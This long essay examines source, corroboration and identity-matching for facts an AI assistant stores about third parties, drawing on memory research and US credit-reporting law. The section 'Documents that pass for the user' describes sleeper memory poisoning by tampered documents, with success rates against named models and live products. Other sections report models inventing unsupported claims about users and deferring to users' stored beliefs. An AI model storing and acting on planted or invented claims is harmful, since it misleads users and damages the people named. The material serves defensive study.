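Sometimes a claim has no original source because the assistant made it up. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures this with a test called MirageBench. The test gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for six pieces of personalised work, including a dating profile, a gift suggestion and a description of the user's flat. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared every claim about the user with the three facts. It found that, depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims rested on a stereotype or on nothing, with an average of 41.6%. Only about a quarter restated what the user had said.

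The tasks account for some of this, since describing a stranger's flat from three facts requires inventing details. The rate was 59% for that kind of task and 27% for choosing a gift. The claims were also about users and appeared in finished pieces of writing rather than in a memory. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the models keep a profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 models steadily added inferred details, and those that added them fastest almost never removed any. But the pilot had only two invented users, and the models had instructions to preserve earlier details.

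If assistants do the same with the people their users mention, the source field needs an entry for "inferred by the assistant". Letting the model fill that in by judging its own work afterwards would be risky. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the independent judge classed 48.7% that way. Across the 12 models, those that classed the fewest of their claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims, although with so few models this could be chance. Within a single model, the self-assessments were at least somewhat informative.

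Delay makes it even harder for a model to recognise its own guesses. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), six models identified their own output almost perfectly when the test placed few demands on memory, but lost that advantage after a delay. An assistant should therefore record whether a claim is its own inference when it writes the claim down, instead of trying to work it out later.

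### Whether a named source makes a model more careful

Even an intact attribution may have little effect on the model that reads it. Kwon showed five models different versions of the false claim about Alice and asked them to decide on requests for access to a computer system. Alice was in fact an ordinary viewer, so the models should have refused most of her requests.

| Wording of the claim | Requests wrongly granted, lowest to highest model |
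|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% on all five |
| The same, prefaced by "a user states" | 47% to 81% |
| The same, credited to a "system of record" | 81% on all five |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% to 40% |
| "A user thinks" that Alice is an admin | 0% on all five |

The 81% figure recurs because it reflects the mix of requests, so it doesn't measure how easily each model is misled. The contrast between the rows matters more. Adding a source to a confident statement had little effect on four of the five models, while expressing doubt had a large effect. "Maya said that Daniel owed rent" is closer to "a user states" than to "a user thinks". If Maya sounded sure in March, an accurate record of her words would contain no doubt.

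The assistant could add the doubt itself, and in Kwon's tests this worked better within the sentence than as a tag. When the sentence described the claim as recorded but never verified, the models granted almost no requests. When Kwon instead attached an "unverified" tag to the record that mem0 had written, they still granted 28% to 52% of requests, compared with 72% without the tag. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrongful grants, but the models then refused to decide even when the memory was correct. Given to Maya's assistant, that instruction would make all her notes about other people useless. Several of the models Kwon tested are old, and newer ones may respond to sources differently.

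Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, found a similar problem in a more recent model, Claude Opus 5. The model had to report an item's colour code or abstain, and its only evidence was a stored record that was often wrong. It adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials. When the record came with ten extra fields, including a status of "unchecked" and two notices of caution, the model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. It also followed correct records less often, in three of 12 trials instead of 11 of 12. The trials were few, and the two versions of the record differed in several ways. In a repeat four days later, the model adopted the false code from the plain record in only seven of 24 trials, so small differences here are not meaningful.

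A user's stored opinions raise the same difficulty, because a note that the user believes something records whose belief it is. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a set of memories about a user and then a question that called for an objective answer. In 200 samples, the memories included a belief or trait that might lead the model to agree with the user, and the median model failed on 97% of them. Another 200 samples paired a question about one part of the user's life with irrelevant memories from another part, and the memories distorted the median model's answer in 53% of those samples.

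Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because the researchers used an automated search to find samples that made models fail. The beliefs were also the user's own and not accusations against anyone else. But the results suggest that a model can identify whose opinion it is reading and still defer to it. Maya's assistant may find it hard to disregard her low opinion of Daniel.

Mao and colleagues found that telling an agent to treat every note as unverified helps somewhat. With MiniMax-M3 under Hermes-Agent, this instruction cut reliance on saved claims from 36.3% to 27.8% on questions in the same field as the claim. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note cut reliance to 30.3%, and taking the claim back in conversation cut it to 33.6%. If Maya mentions in June that Daniel has paid, the assistant should update the note rather than rely on her remark to cancel it out.

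Ordinary software can also act on the source field before the model sees anything, as it can with an expiry date. If *s*ₑ is the source and basis of a claim, and *S*ₚ the set that the developer accepts for purpose *p*, the retrieval step would return the claim only if

*s*ₑ ∈ *S*ₚ

The assistant could then use Maya's first-hand account when helping her write to Daniel, but withhold hearsay and its own inferences when she asks for advice on a friend's behalf. This requires the field to be filled in correctly, but doesn't rely on the model's ability to weigh a source.

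### Documents that pass for the user

An attacker can make that entry wrong. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues studied attacks like the one that planted the claim about Daniel. They call this sleeper memory poisoning, because the false memory has no effect until a later conversation. The attacker needs no access to the user's account and doesn't have to be present when the memory takes effect. The user only has to ask the assistant to read a document that the attacker has tampered with.

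They tested 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, using 15 kinds of source such as news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 pairs the memory was meant to change how the assistant talked to the user, and in 200 it was meant to change what the assistant did with its tools. An attack counted as a success only if the stored memory had the meaning the attacker wanted. They then tested retrieval and use separately, with false memories already in the store, so that even a model that rarely saved them could be tested fairly on these later steps.

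| Model | Saved, conversation | Saved, actions | Used, conversation | Used, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |

The "saved" columns are for assistants that write their own memories. The "used" columns give the share of later conversations in which the assistant retrieved a false memory and acted on it when asked about a related subject. A single success rate would hide the difference between saving and using false memories. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory about conversation but used only about half of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to fool at the start and the least likely to use its tools to act on a false memory,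 but it still did so 60% of the time.

Retrieval did little to stop the attacks. The system brought back the false memory at least 90% of the time on related questions, but only 3% to 8% of the time on unrelated questions about conversation. With all three steps combined, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases on related questions about conversation, depending on the model. The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 out of 25 worked on each. This confirms that live products were vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often an average attempt would work, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

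The assistant misattributes the text by storing what the document's author wrote as something it learned from or about the user. In the planted version of Maya's case, a correct record would name the file as the source, and the assistant could treat the claim as it would any anonymous allegation. The tests support this explanation. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini, so the way a system marks off outside text affects what the model treats as coming from the user.

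Marking that text more clearly helped some models much more than others. The researchers enclosed each document in labels that identified it as untrusted and reminded the model not to form memories from it. For attacks on conversation, this cut the share of false memories that GPT-5.5 saved to 4.6%, and the shares for Claude and Gemini to zero. GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% and DeepSeek 78.8%. When the attackers adapted to the defence, GPT-5.4's share rose to 84.0%.

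All the planted memories concerned the user, such as a preference she did not have. It is reasonable to infer that an attacker could plant an accusation against someone else in the same way, because the same writing step handles both. But an assistant might be less likely to save details about people other than its user, or less likely to save an accusation than a soft drink preference. The researchers also found that false personal attributes were among the harder memories to plant.

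### Tying a memory's authority to its origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a stricter use of provenance. The system labels every memory by the channel it came through: the user's own input, a trusted tool, the assistant's own writing, or outside content such as a web page. That label, not the memory's wording, determines whether the memory can lead to a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings.

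Louck identifies three ways a claim can lose the record of its origin. An assistant may summarise a web page in its own words, so the note looks like the assistant's own conclusion. It may pass outside text to a trusted tool and later get it back as that tool's output. For example, a claim from an unknown file might seem more credible after passing through Maya's bookkeeping software. Or someone may supply several items that repeat one claim, so that it appears to have wide support.

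Louck's answer to the first two is that a memory inherits the lowest level of trust among everything that went into it. If *a* stands for the level of authority and *D*(*x*) for the inputs from which the system derived *x*, the rule is roughly

*a*(*x*) = min { *a*(*d*) : *d* ∈ *D*(*x*) }

Summarising a claim or passing it through a trusted tool then can't raise the level. To guard against manufactured agreement, the system ignores repetition and counts only trusted sources that are independent of each other, with separate identities, separate organisations and no shared data supplier. An outside claim can lead to an action if two such sources back it, or if the user approves that exact action. This rule doesn't settle how much independent agreement adds to the case for believing a claim.

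Louck proved that the rule works in a simplified model of an assistant with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. A program called a model checker examined all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which outside content led to an action without the required backing or approval. It also found that the protection fails if the system doesn't fix a memory's origin when it writes the memory, or if it judges a memory by its content or by a link that rewriting can break. A further computer check showed that no single step can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck extends this by hand to any number of memories and sessions, but there is no complete computer-checked proof of the general case yet.

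The rule also worked in experiments with eight models. Agents without a defence carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised the origin. With the rule in place, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents still carried out every legitimate action that had enough backing. But users sometimes have to confirm an action that the assistant would otherwise have taken by itself.

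### Why a correct origin does not make a claim true

Louck's guarantee covers much less of Daniel's problem than those results might suggest, because it applies only to actions, and advising Maya's friend against a tenant is an answer. Louck says that untrusted memories can still influence answers, and in the experiments they often did under every defence tested, including Louck's. A developer could extend the rule by treating advice about a named person as an action, but the assistant would then have to recognise such advice in free conversation.

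The proof also assumes that every label is correct when the system assigns it. This assumption is easier to satisfy in a payment system with authenticated connections than in a chat window. If Maya copies an email from her letting agent into her message, a system that labels text only by the channel it came through will label the agent's words as hers.

The larger problem is that the user has the highest level of trust. That makes sense for a payment, because the money is Maya's to spend, but her approval cannot settle whether Daniel paid his rent. If she is lying about him, the system will correctly record that the claim came from her and give it full authority. In their survey, Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish permission to write a memory from the factual basis for acting on it. They also describe tests by Karunanidhi in which plainly worded false statements passed the content filters.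 Giving less weight to untrusted sources could restore accuracy there, but it also shut out true information from those sources.

The record is most useful to Daniel against the planted claim, because there it should name a file as the source instead of Maya. It could also help with the second Daniel Ortiz if it identifies Maya's former tenant by something besides his name. But whether Maya is right, mistaken or lying, the correct record is the same, an unconfirmed first-hand claim that the user made on 3 March. The assistant can at least ask her in November whether the debt is still outstanding, which might prompt her to check the account she had forgotten about, but if she invented the debt, she will just say yes.

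## Requiring corroboration and a correct identity match

If Maya could be mistaken or lying, the assistant needs a second source. It could treat every adverse claim as unconfirmed, and not store it as fact or use it against the subject, until someone else supports it. Corroboration wouldn't protect the second Daniel Ortiz, because even several witnesses could truthfully confirm a debt that another man owes. The assistant would also have to check that the friend's applicant is Maya's former tenant.

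### Accusations from neighbours, friends and associates

Congress added a corroboration rule to the FCRA in 1996. It appears in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of investigative consumer reports*, which covers reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. The rule applies to adverse information from interviews with the subject's neighbours, friends or associates, or with anyone else who knows of the matter. An agency may report such information only if it has followed reasonable procedures to get confirmation from an additional source with "independent and direct knowledge", or if the person interviewed is "the best possible source".

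"Independent" excludes someone who is only repeating the first source, and "direct" excludes someone who heard about the matter from anybody else. Read literally, though, the first condition only requires an agency to make a reasonable attempt at confirmation. An assistant should be stricter and keep a claim marked as unconfirmed if the attempt fails.

An older case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, *Millstone v. O'Hanlon Reports, Inc* (1974), shows what can happen without a real second source. In 1971 the newspaper editor James Millstone moved from Washington to St. Louis and took out car insurance. The insurer ordered a report on him from a firm called O'Hanlon, then decided to cancel the policy, but reversed that decision a day later when his insurance agent vouched for him. O'Hanlon's file described Millstone as a "hippy type" whom neighbours strongly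 suspected of using drugs, and repeated a rumour that neighbours had evicted him from three previous homes.

O'Hanlon's investigator had approached four neighbours. One refused to talk and two knew nothing first-hand, so all of this came from the fourth, yet the report claimed that every source agreed. The firm's own manual told staff to verify adverse information with at least one other source. But the investigator earned about $1.85 for the report, and investigators typically completed 140 to 160 reports every two weeks. The judge found that O'Hanlon had wilfully broken the law and awarded Millstone $2,500 in actual damages and $25,000 in punitive damages.

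An assistant could make the same mistake without any dishonesty. If Maya complains about Daniel in March and her letting agent mentions the debt in an email in April, the assistant might write in its summary that several people have had trouble with him. To apply a corroboration rule, the assistant has to record each source separately and note how that source learned the information.

Confirmation can also go out of date. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on investigative consumer reports*, an agency may not repeat adverse information from an earlier investigative report unless it verifies the information again or received it within the previous three months. Public records are exempt. By this standard, Maya's assistant could rely on what she said on 3 March until early June, but in November it would have to check again, and might learn that Daniel had paid. An expiry date would remove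 the note even if he still owed the money, while this rule would let the assistant keep using it after confirming the debt.

### What courts mean by "maximum possible accuracy"

A more general duty applies to every consumer report, including those that involve no interviews. The U.S. Code requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This does not require bureaus to guarantee accuracy. The FTC (1980), a US consumer protection agency, explained that Congress expected some errors and chose not to make bureaus liable for every one.

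*Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, shows how judges apply the duty. When Sandra Cortez went to buy a car in 2005, the dealer's credit report from TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, carried an alert that her name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. The woman on the list was Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. Cortez was born in 1944, and TransUnion had her date of birth on file. A jury found TransUnion liable, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

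To decide whether a bureau's procedures are reasonable, the court weighs the potential harm from an error against the burden of preventing it. If a check lowers the chance of error by Δ*q*, an error does harm *H*, and the check costs *c*, a simple version of this test requires the check when

Δ*q* · *H* > *c*

Comparing the two already available birth dates would have cost TransUnion almost nothing. The company argued that it had only passed on information from the government, but the court held that a bureau remains responsible for linking information from others to a particular consumer. A company that runs an assistant might similarly argue that it only stores what users type. That would be a poor excuse for retrieving a claim about the wrong person, even if the FCRA doesn't apply to the company.

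A literally true statement can also fail the test if it misleads. The Third Circuit cited an earlier decision on the difference between reporting that someone was "involved" in a credit card scam and reporting that she was one of its victims. Similarly, an assistant's memory that "Maya had a rent dispute with Daniel Ortiz" could be true but misleading because it leaves out that Daniel won.

A clear warning can sometimes make a report of a name-only match accurate. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Erickson v. First Advantage Background Services Corp* (2020), a youth baseball league checked a volunteer coach, Keith Erickson, against registers of sex offenders. The search found his estranged father, who had the same name. The report stated that only the first and last names matched, that the record might belong to someone else, and that the league had to compare photographs and other details on a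 state website. The court held that the report was accurate because the league had asked for such a search and knew it had to check further. It added that a vague remark about possible errors would not make a misleading report accurate.

That decision offers limited support for putting a warning on Maya's note. The league had agreed to investigate any name match, while Maya's friend has made no such promise and may have no way to investigate. Kwon's tests also showed that a model may give an "unverified" tag little weight.

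### Applying the rule to Maya

An assistant could apply these rules in five steps:

1. Save the claim as unconfirmed, with the name of its source and how that person knows.
2. Decide whether the source is the best possible one for that particular claim.
3. If not, look for a second source with direct knowledge that doesn't depend on the first.
4. Before using the claim, confirm that it concerns the right person.
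5. If the claim is more than three months old, check whether it is still true.

The second step depends on the claim as well as the speaker. Maya could make several accusations against Daniel in one conversation and be a good source for only some of them:

| Claim | How Maya knows | Best source? | Possible confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He left owing three months' rent | He owed it to her | Probably | Bank statements or a court judgment |
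| He damaged the kitchen | She inspected the flat | Probably | Dated photographs or a contractor's invoice |
| His last employer sacked him for stealing | A neighbour told her | No | The employer |
| An earlier landlord evicted him | Her letting agent told her | No | That landlord or a court record |

The exception for the best possible source would let the assistant accept Maya's claim about the unpaid rent whether she is right, mistaken or lying, because she is the best-placed witness in all three cases. She also has a financial interest in the matter, unlike a neighbour gossiping about Millstone.

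A developer could avoid much of this problem by applying the exception to records instead of people. The best source on a payment is usually the account that received it. Asking for statements from every account Daniel might have used could catch an honest mistake. A malicious user could still forge a statement, but that would take more effort than typing a false claim.

### How much a second source adds

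The value of confirmation depends on how much more likely it is when the claim is true. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before anyone confirms it, and let *L* be the probability of getting confirmation if it is true divided by the probability if it is false. Confirmation multiplies the odds by *L*:

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = *L* · *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the rumour about Daniel's last job has a 60% chance of being true, or odds of 1.5 to 1. His former manager, who knows what happened and has never spoken to Maya or her neighbour, confirms it. If the manager is five times as likely to confirm the rumour when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 7.5 to 1, and the probability to 7.5/8.5, or about 88%.

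Now suppose the second person is another neighbour who heard the story from the first. He would be just as likely to repeat it if it were false, so *L* is 1 and the probability stays at 60%. Ten more neighbours who heard it from the same person wouldn't change it either.

Often the assistant can't tell whether the second source is independent. Say an independent source would confirm a true claim 75% of the time and a false one 15% of the time, while someone who is just repeating the story always confirms it. The benefit falls quickly as copying becomes more likely:

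| Chance that the second source is only repeating the first | Chance that the claim is true after confirmation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 100% | 60% |

Sources can depend on each other without communicating. If Maya's letting agent looks up Daniel's payments in a spreadsheet that Maya keeps, an error in the spreadsheet will mislead them both. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by manufacturing agreement, but ordinary gossip and shared records can also produce misleading agreement without an attacker.

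One good confirmation may not be enough for every use. At 88%, the claim still has a 12% chance of being false, which is under the 20% limit for advising Maya but over the 10% limit for advising her friend. A second independent confirmation of the same strength raises the probability to 97.4%. The assistant would need a third for the list shared by local landlords, where the limit was 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why requiring two sources for every use would be too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

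### A true claim about the wrong person

All of this concerns whether someone named Daniel Ortiz did what the claim says. If *p* is the probability that he did, and *m* the probability that he is the man who has applied for the flat, the probability that the claim is true of the applicant is

*p* · *m*

Suppose the debt is 97.4% likely to be real, but three men named Daniel Ortiz are looking for flats in the city and nothing indicates which of them has applied. The chance that the applicant owes Maya rent is then about 32%. The assistant would need to be more than 92% sure it has the right man to bring the risk of error below 10%, even if many people could testify to the debt.

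Credit bureaus often wrongly match two people and put one person's information in the other's file, which is then called a mixed file. The usual causes are similar names and similar US Social Security numbers. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), the bureaus accept a match on seven of the number's nine digits. The center, an advocacy group, wants states to require all nine.

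A strict rule would leave out a real account whenever a lender mistyped a digit. But if any seven matching positions are enough, every number has 2,997 near matches among the billion possible combinations. The bureau must then rely largely on the name, which is little help if it is common or runs in the family. In an earlier case that the Third Circuit described in *Cortez*, a man's credit report listed a tax lien against his father, who had the same name. The bureau corrected the file and added a warning not to confuse the two men, but more than two years later the son's report still showed the lien.

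Checking a record again doesn't necessarily show that it belongs to the right person. In *Williams v. First Advantage*, a background screening firm linked a job applicant to criminal records by name, date of birth, state and sex. It then "confirmed" the match by looking up the court records online, without comparing a Social Security number, an address or any other new detail. The lookup could establish that the records existed, but it added little evidence that they were his.

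### The terrorist alerts in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

Matching people by name alone led to a much larger case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). Since 2002, TransUnion had been selling the kind of alert that appeared on Cortez's report. Its software compared only a consumer's first and last names with those on the government's list. In February 2011, six months after the *Cortez* decision, a car salesman in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because Ramirez's name was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy the car in her name.

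Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. During the seven months that the case covered, TransUnion sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them but not on the other 6,332. A jury awarded the whole group more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The appeals court noted that the company was able to run more accurate searches and that the 2010 decision had put it on notice. Its opinion is reprinted in the appendix that TransUnion (2020) filed with the Supreme Court.

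The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose alerts had gone to businesses could seek damages in federal court over TransUnion's matching procedures. The majority reasoned that describing someone to a business as a potential terrorist causes a harm much like defamation, but that an alert nobody outside the company has seen is like an insulting letter its author keeps in a drawer. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reported that Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the Court's three liberals, argued that the others had also been harmed.

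The majority assumed for this case that TransUnion had broken its duty of accuracy, and decided only who had suffered the kind of injury that allows a person to sue for damages. The decision therefore did not approve the company's methods, though it can be misread that way. The majority also left room for people to seek a court order against a future harm that is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

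The distinction fits an assistant's memory, because a false note about Daniel does him no harm until the assistant retrieves and uses it. That makes the identity check in November more urgent than any check in March. But the 6,332 people went through the same faulty matching as the rest, and were luckier only because no business had received their reports during those months. If a developer fixes errors only after they reach someone, the other errors will stay in memory until a user's question leads the assistant to use them. The majority also observed that many of the 6,332 may not have known about their alerts, and Daniel may not know about his note either.

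Later in 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, declared in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* that matching by name alone violates the duty of accuracy. It warned that even a name and date of birth could identify the wrong person. The CFPB's director also said that name-only errors are probably more common among Hispanic, Black and Asian people, because their surnames are less varied than those of white Americans. According to WBK, a law firm, the director warned companies not to rely on a disclaimer that a report might concern someone else, a stricter position than the court took in *Erickson*.

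The regulator withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with 66 other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The withdrawal also didn't change the statute or overturn decisions such as *Cortez*.

### Notes filed under a first name

A personal assistant usually has less identifying information than TransUnion had. People rarely mention a surname when they talk about someone they know, let alone a date of birth. If Maya has a tenant, a cousin and a plumber all called Daniel, an assistant that files its notes by first name could create a small mixed file, with the tenant's unpaid rent, the cousin's new baby and the plumber's high boiler prices all recorded under one person. If Maya later asked whether to lend her cousin money, the assistant might advise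 her not to because of her tenant's debt.

The assistant could also record one man as several people. If Maya complains about "Daniel Ortiz" in March and mentions in June that "Dan from the flat" has paid, the assistant might store the accusation under one name and the correction under the other. Stricter matching would make this error more common, but looser matching would combine more records that belong to different people. For adverse claims, it is safer to match accusations strictly and corrections loosely. A loosely matched correction should only prompt the assistant to ask whether the debt is still outstanding, because automatically marking it as paid could hide a real debt.

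The assistant can identify people by their connection to the user instead of by official numbers. A note about "the Daniel Ortiz who rented Maya's flat until February" would be hard to confuse with one about her cousin. In November, the assistant could ask whether the applicant's form lists Maya's flat as a previous address. If it does, he is almost certainly her former tenant. If it doesn't, he may be someone else, or he may be the tenant and have left the address out because of the debt. In that case, the assistant should say nothing about the debt unless another detail confirms that he is the tenant.

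### What a check can cost the subject

Checking a rumour can also hurt the person the check is meant to protect. To confirm the rumour about Daniel's last job, somebody would have to ask his former employer whether he was a thief, which would spread it to anyone there who hadn't heard it. An assistant that searched the web instead would collect more information about Daniel than Maya supplied, and it might match results to him by name alone, so some of them could be about someone else.

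Both court cases about individual neighbours and relatives show this drawback. When Millstone protested, O'Hanlon reinvestigated and moved to correct the drug allegations, but it also collected new complaints about his wife's language and his children's behaviour in a neighbour's garden. Erickson's report was accurate and carefully labelled, yet he was so humiliated that he gave up coaching his son's team, and his family changed its surname.

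US law requires anyone who orders an investigative report to tell the subject in writing within three days of first requesting it. An insurance company gave Millstone a notice of this kind in 1971. An assistant that quietly made enquiries about Daniel would give him less warning than Millstone had.

Identity checks raise a similar problem, because the details that distinguish one Daniel Ortiz from another are themselves personal data. Collecting his date of birth and past addresses in case they are needed would make the memory more accurate but also more invasive. Claude never stores government identity numbers, so it couldn't match people by Social Security number. A reasonable compromise is to check only when someone wants to use the claim, ask only for evidence the user already has, and avoid contacting anyone else unless the subject has agreed.

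### When there is only one witness

Often no independent evidence exists. A landlord may have accepted cash without giving a receipt, and an insult or a threat may leave no trace. An assistant that deleted every claim it couldn't confirm would favour accusations backed by paperwork, regardless of how serious they are.

The same arithmetic shows when a lack of confirmation should count against a claim. Suppose Daniel's former manager would confirm a true rumour 75% of the time and a false one 15% of the time. If the assistant asks her and she doesn't confirm it, the probability falls from 60% to about 31%. But if the claim is about something that happened in private, a neighbour might confirm it only 5% of the time if it were true and 1% if it were false. The neighbour's confirmation would raise the probability just as much as the manager's, because each is five times as likely to confirm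 a true claim as a false one. But if the neighbour didn't confirm it, the probability would only fall from 60% to 59%.

This matters most to victims. The woman who told her assistant that her former husband was violent may be the only witness besides him. Contacting his friends or relatives for confirmation could alert him to what she has said and put her in danger. Under the FCRA's wording, she could count as the best possible source, so the law would not always require a second one. But the assistant can't tell her apart from a user who has invented the violence.

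Requiring corroboration only for some uses would help. The assistant could plan a safe handover of the children on the woman's word alone. If she asked it to write to his employer about the violence, it could help her describe, in her own name, what she experienced, without presenting the claim as established fact.

The missing witness to Maya's claim is easier to identify. Daniel would know whether he had paid, and his bank statements could show where the money went, but a corroboration rule doesn't require anyone to ask him.

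## Letting the person named see and dispute a claim

Daniel can answer some questions about the note better than anyone else, and he has the most reason to look for proof that he paid, because his next home is at risk.

He has a reason to lie too, so his reply needs weighing like anyone else's word. The odds calculation for a second source works for him as well. With a claim that starts out 90% likely to be true, and some invented figures for his behaviour, the results are:

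| Daniel's response when asked | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Claim is true after this response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it and sends a bank record | 1% | 50% | 15% |
| Denies it without evidence | 24% | 40% | 84% |
| Does not reply | 75% | 10% | 99% |

A denial without evidence barely changes the probability that he owes the money, but a bank record would nearly settle the question. His silence is evidence against him only if somebody asked him about the debt. If nobody did, he would be silent whether or not he owed the money, so the probability would stay at 90%.

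A right to object is therefore little use to someone who can't see the claim. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes this point about automated decisions in Europe, where the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain decisions but contains little detail on how it should work. That right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it probably wouldn't help an applicant whom Maya's friend turned down herself.

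Proposals for AI memory mostly give the user the right to see and dispute what is stored. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators require memories that users can easily find, inspect and edit. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that users should be able to challenge a particular memory through a documented process. None of the many remedies that Chen and colleagues catalogue lets a person dispute what somebody else's assistant has stored about them.

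Services that use AI to simulate dead people, a related kind of product, rarely give outsiders a clear way to object. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) looked for ways to object to 93 of these systems. Only 11 described a clear process for handling impersonation or takedown. Another 52 pointed to a generic report form, 12 gave only an email address and 18 showed no way to object. A generic form may not tell someone without an account what evidence to send, who will review it or how to appeal.

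### Finding out that a claim exists

Credit reporting has a full procedure that starts with the decision. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who turns a person down partly because of a consumer report must tell the person so and name the bureau that supplied it. The notice must also say that the person can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute anything in it.

Maya's friend didn't buy a report, so another rule in the same section fits her better. It applies when a lender refuses someone personal credit because of information from a source other than a bureau. The lender must tell the applicant that he may ask for the reasons. If he asks in writing within 60 days, the lender must disclose "the nature of the information" but doesn't have to say who supplied it.

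This rule covers credit, not flats, but a developer could adopt the idea. Daniel would then learn that somebody had reported unpaid rent. However, the friend can simply say that she chose another applicant. The Act leaves federal agencies to enforce these notices, and no agency is going to monitor what one landlord tells another in private.

The next step is access to the file. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* entitles people to see everything in their file, the sources of most of it, and the name of anyone who obtained a report on them in the past year, or the past two years if the report was for a job. An AI company has no file on Daniel, so to answer his request it would have to create one by searching every user's account for his name and reading the notes to work out which Daniel Ortiz each one is about.

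Even Maya may be unable to see some notes. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) distinguishes "visible" memory, which users can open, from "internal" memory, which may be hidden from them. Listing everyone who received the assistant's advice would be no easier. The assistant gave the advice to Maya, who passed it on, so her friend would not appear even in a perfect log.

There is already a dispute over whether any of these rights apply to AI products. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a January 2026 complaint, argues that an AI company's profiles of job applicants are consumer reports, and that applicants who may never have heard of the company get no meaningful chance to review or dispute them. Eightfold replied that it is a software company and doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

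### The dispute and the investigation

Once a consumer disputes an item, the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* gives the bureau five business days to pass the dispute to the furnisher, along with all the relevant information the consumer has sent. The bureau must investigate free of charge within 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends relevant information during that time. Until 1996 the law required only that the bureau finish "within a reasonable period of time". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) complains that, in practice, bureaus tend to accept whatever the furnisher replies.

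In Daniel's case the furnisher is Maya, so her assistant would send her his objection and perhaps his bank statements. That might be acceptable between a landlord and a former tenant, but it would be dangerous if the user were a stalker. Suppose a man's assistant holds false notes about a woman who has left him. If she disputed them, he would learn from the required notice that she knew about them, and any document she attached could reveal her new address.

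Thirty days is also too long for Daniel, since someone else will have moved into the flat by then. An assistant could stop using the claim on the day he disputed it, which the Act doesn't require of bureaus. But a person with a bad record could then suspend an accurate warning for a month just by filing a form.

A bureau may drop a dispute that is frivolous or gives too little information to investigate, but it must tell the consumer why and what else it needs. Daniel would have trouble providing even enough information for an investigation, because if he can't read the note, he can only guess that it concerns rent.

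### Deletion, reply and reinsertion

The bureau must correct or delete any item that it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. This rule favours the consumer, since the bureau can't keep an accusation just because nobody has disproved it. It works reasonably well when the furnisher is a bank with account records. Under the same rule, Maya's assistant would have to delete the note if she ignored its question or had no evidence beyond her own word.

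If a developer copied only this part of the Act, an abuser could erase what his victim had said about him. In the case of the woman whose former husband was violent, he would dispute the note, no independent record would exist, and the assistant would delete a warning that she needs.

When an investigation doesn't settle the matter, the consumer may add a short statement to his file. The bureau can limit the statement to 100 words if it helps him write it, and must normally note the dispute in later reports that contain the item. Maya's note could likewise read "Maya says that Daniel left owing three months' rent, and Daniel says that he paid in February". Kwon's experiments suggest putting the disagreement in the sentence itself rather than in a separate tag. But Maya would see Daniel's statement the next time she opened her memory settings.

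The consumer can also have the bureau notify people who received the disputed item within the past six months for most reports, or two years for employment reports. Maya's assistant can't notify her friend because it doesn't know who the friend is. It could only ask Maya to tell the friend.

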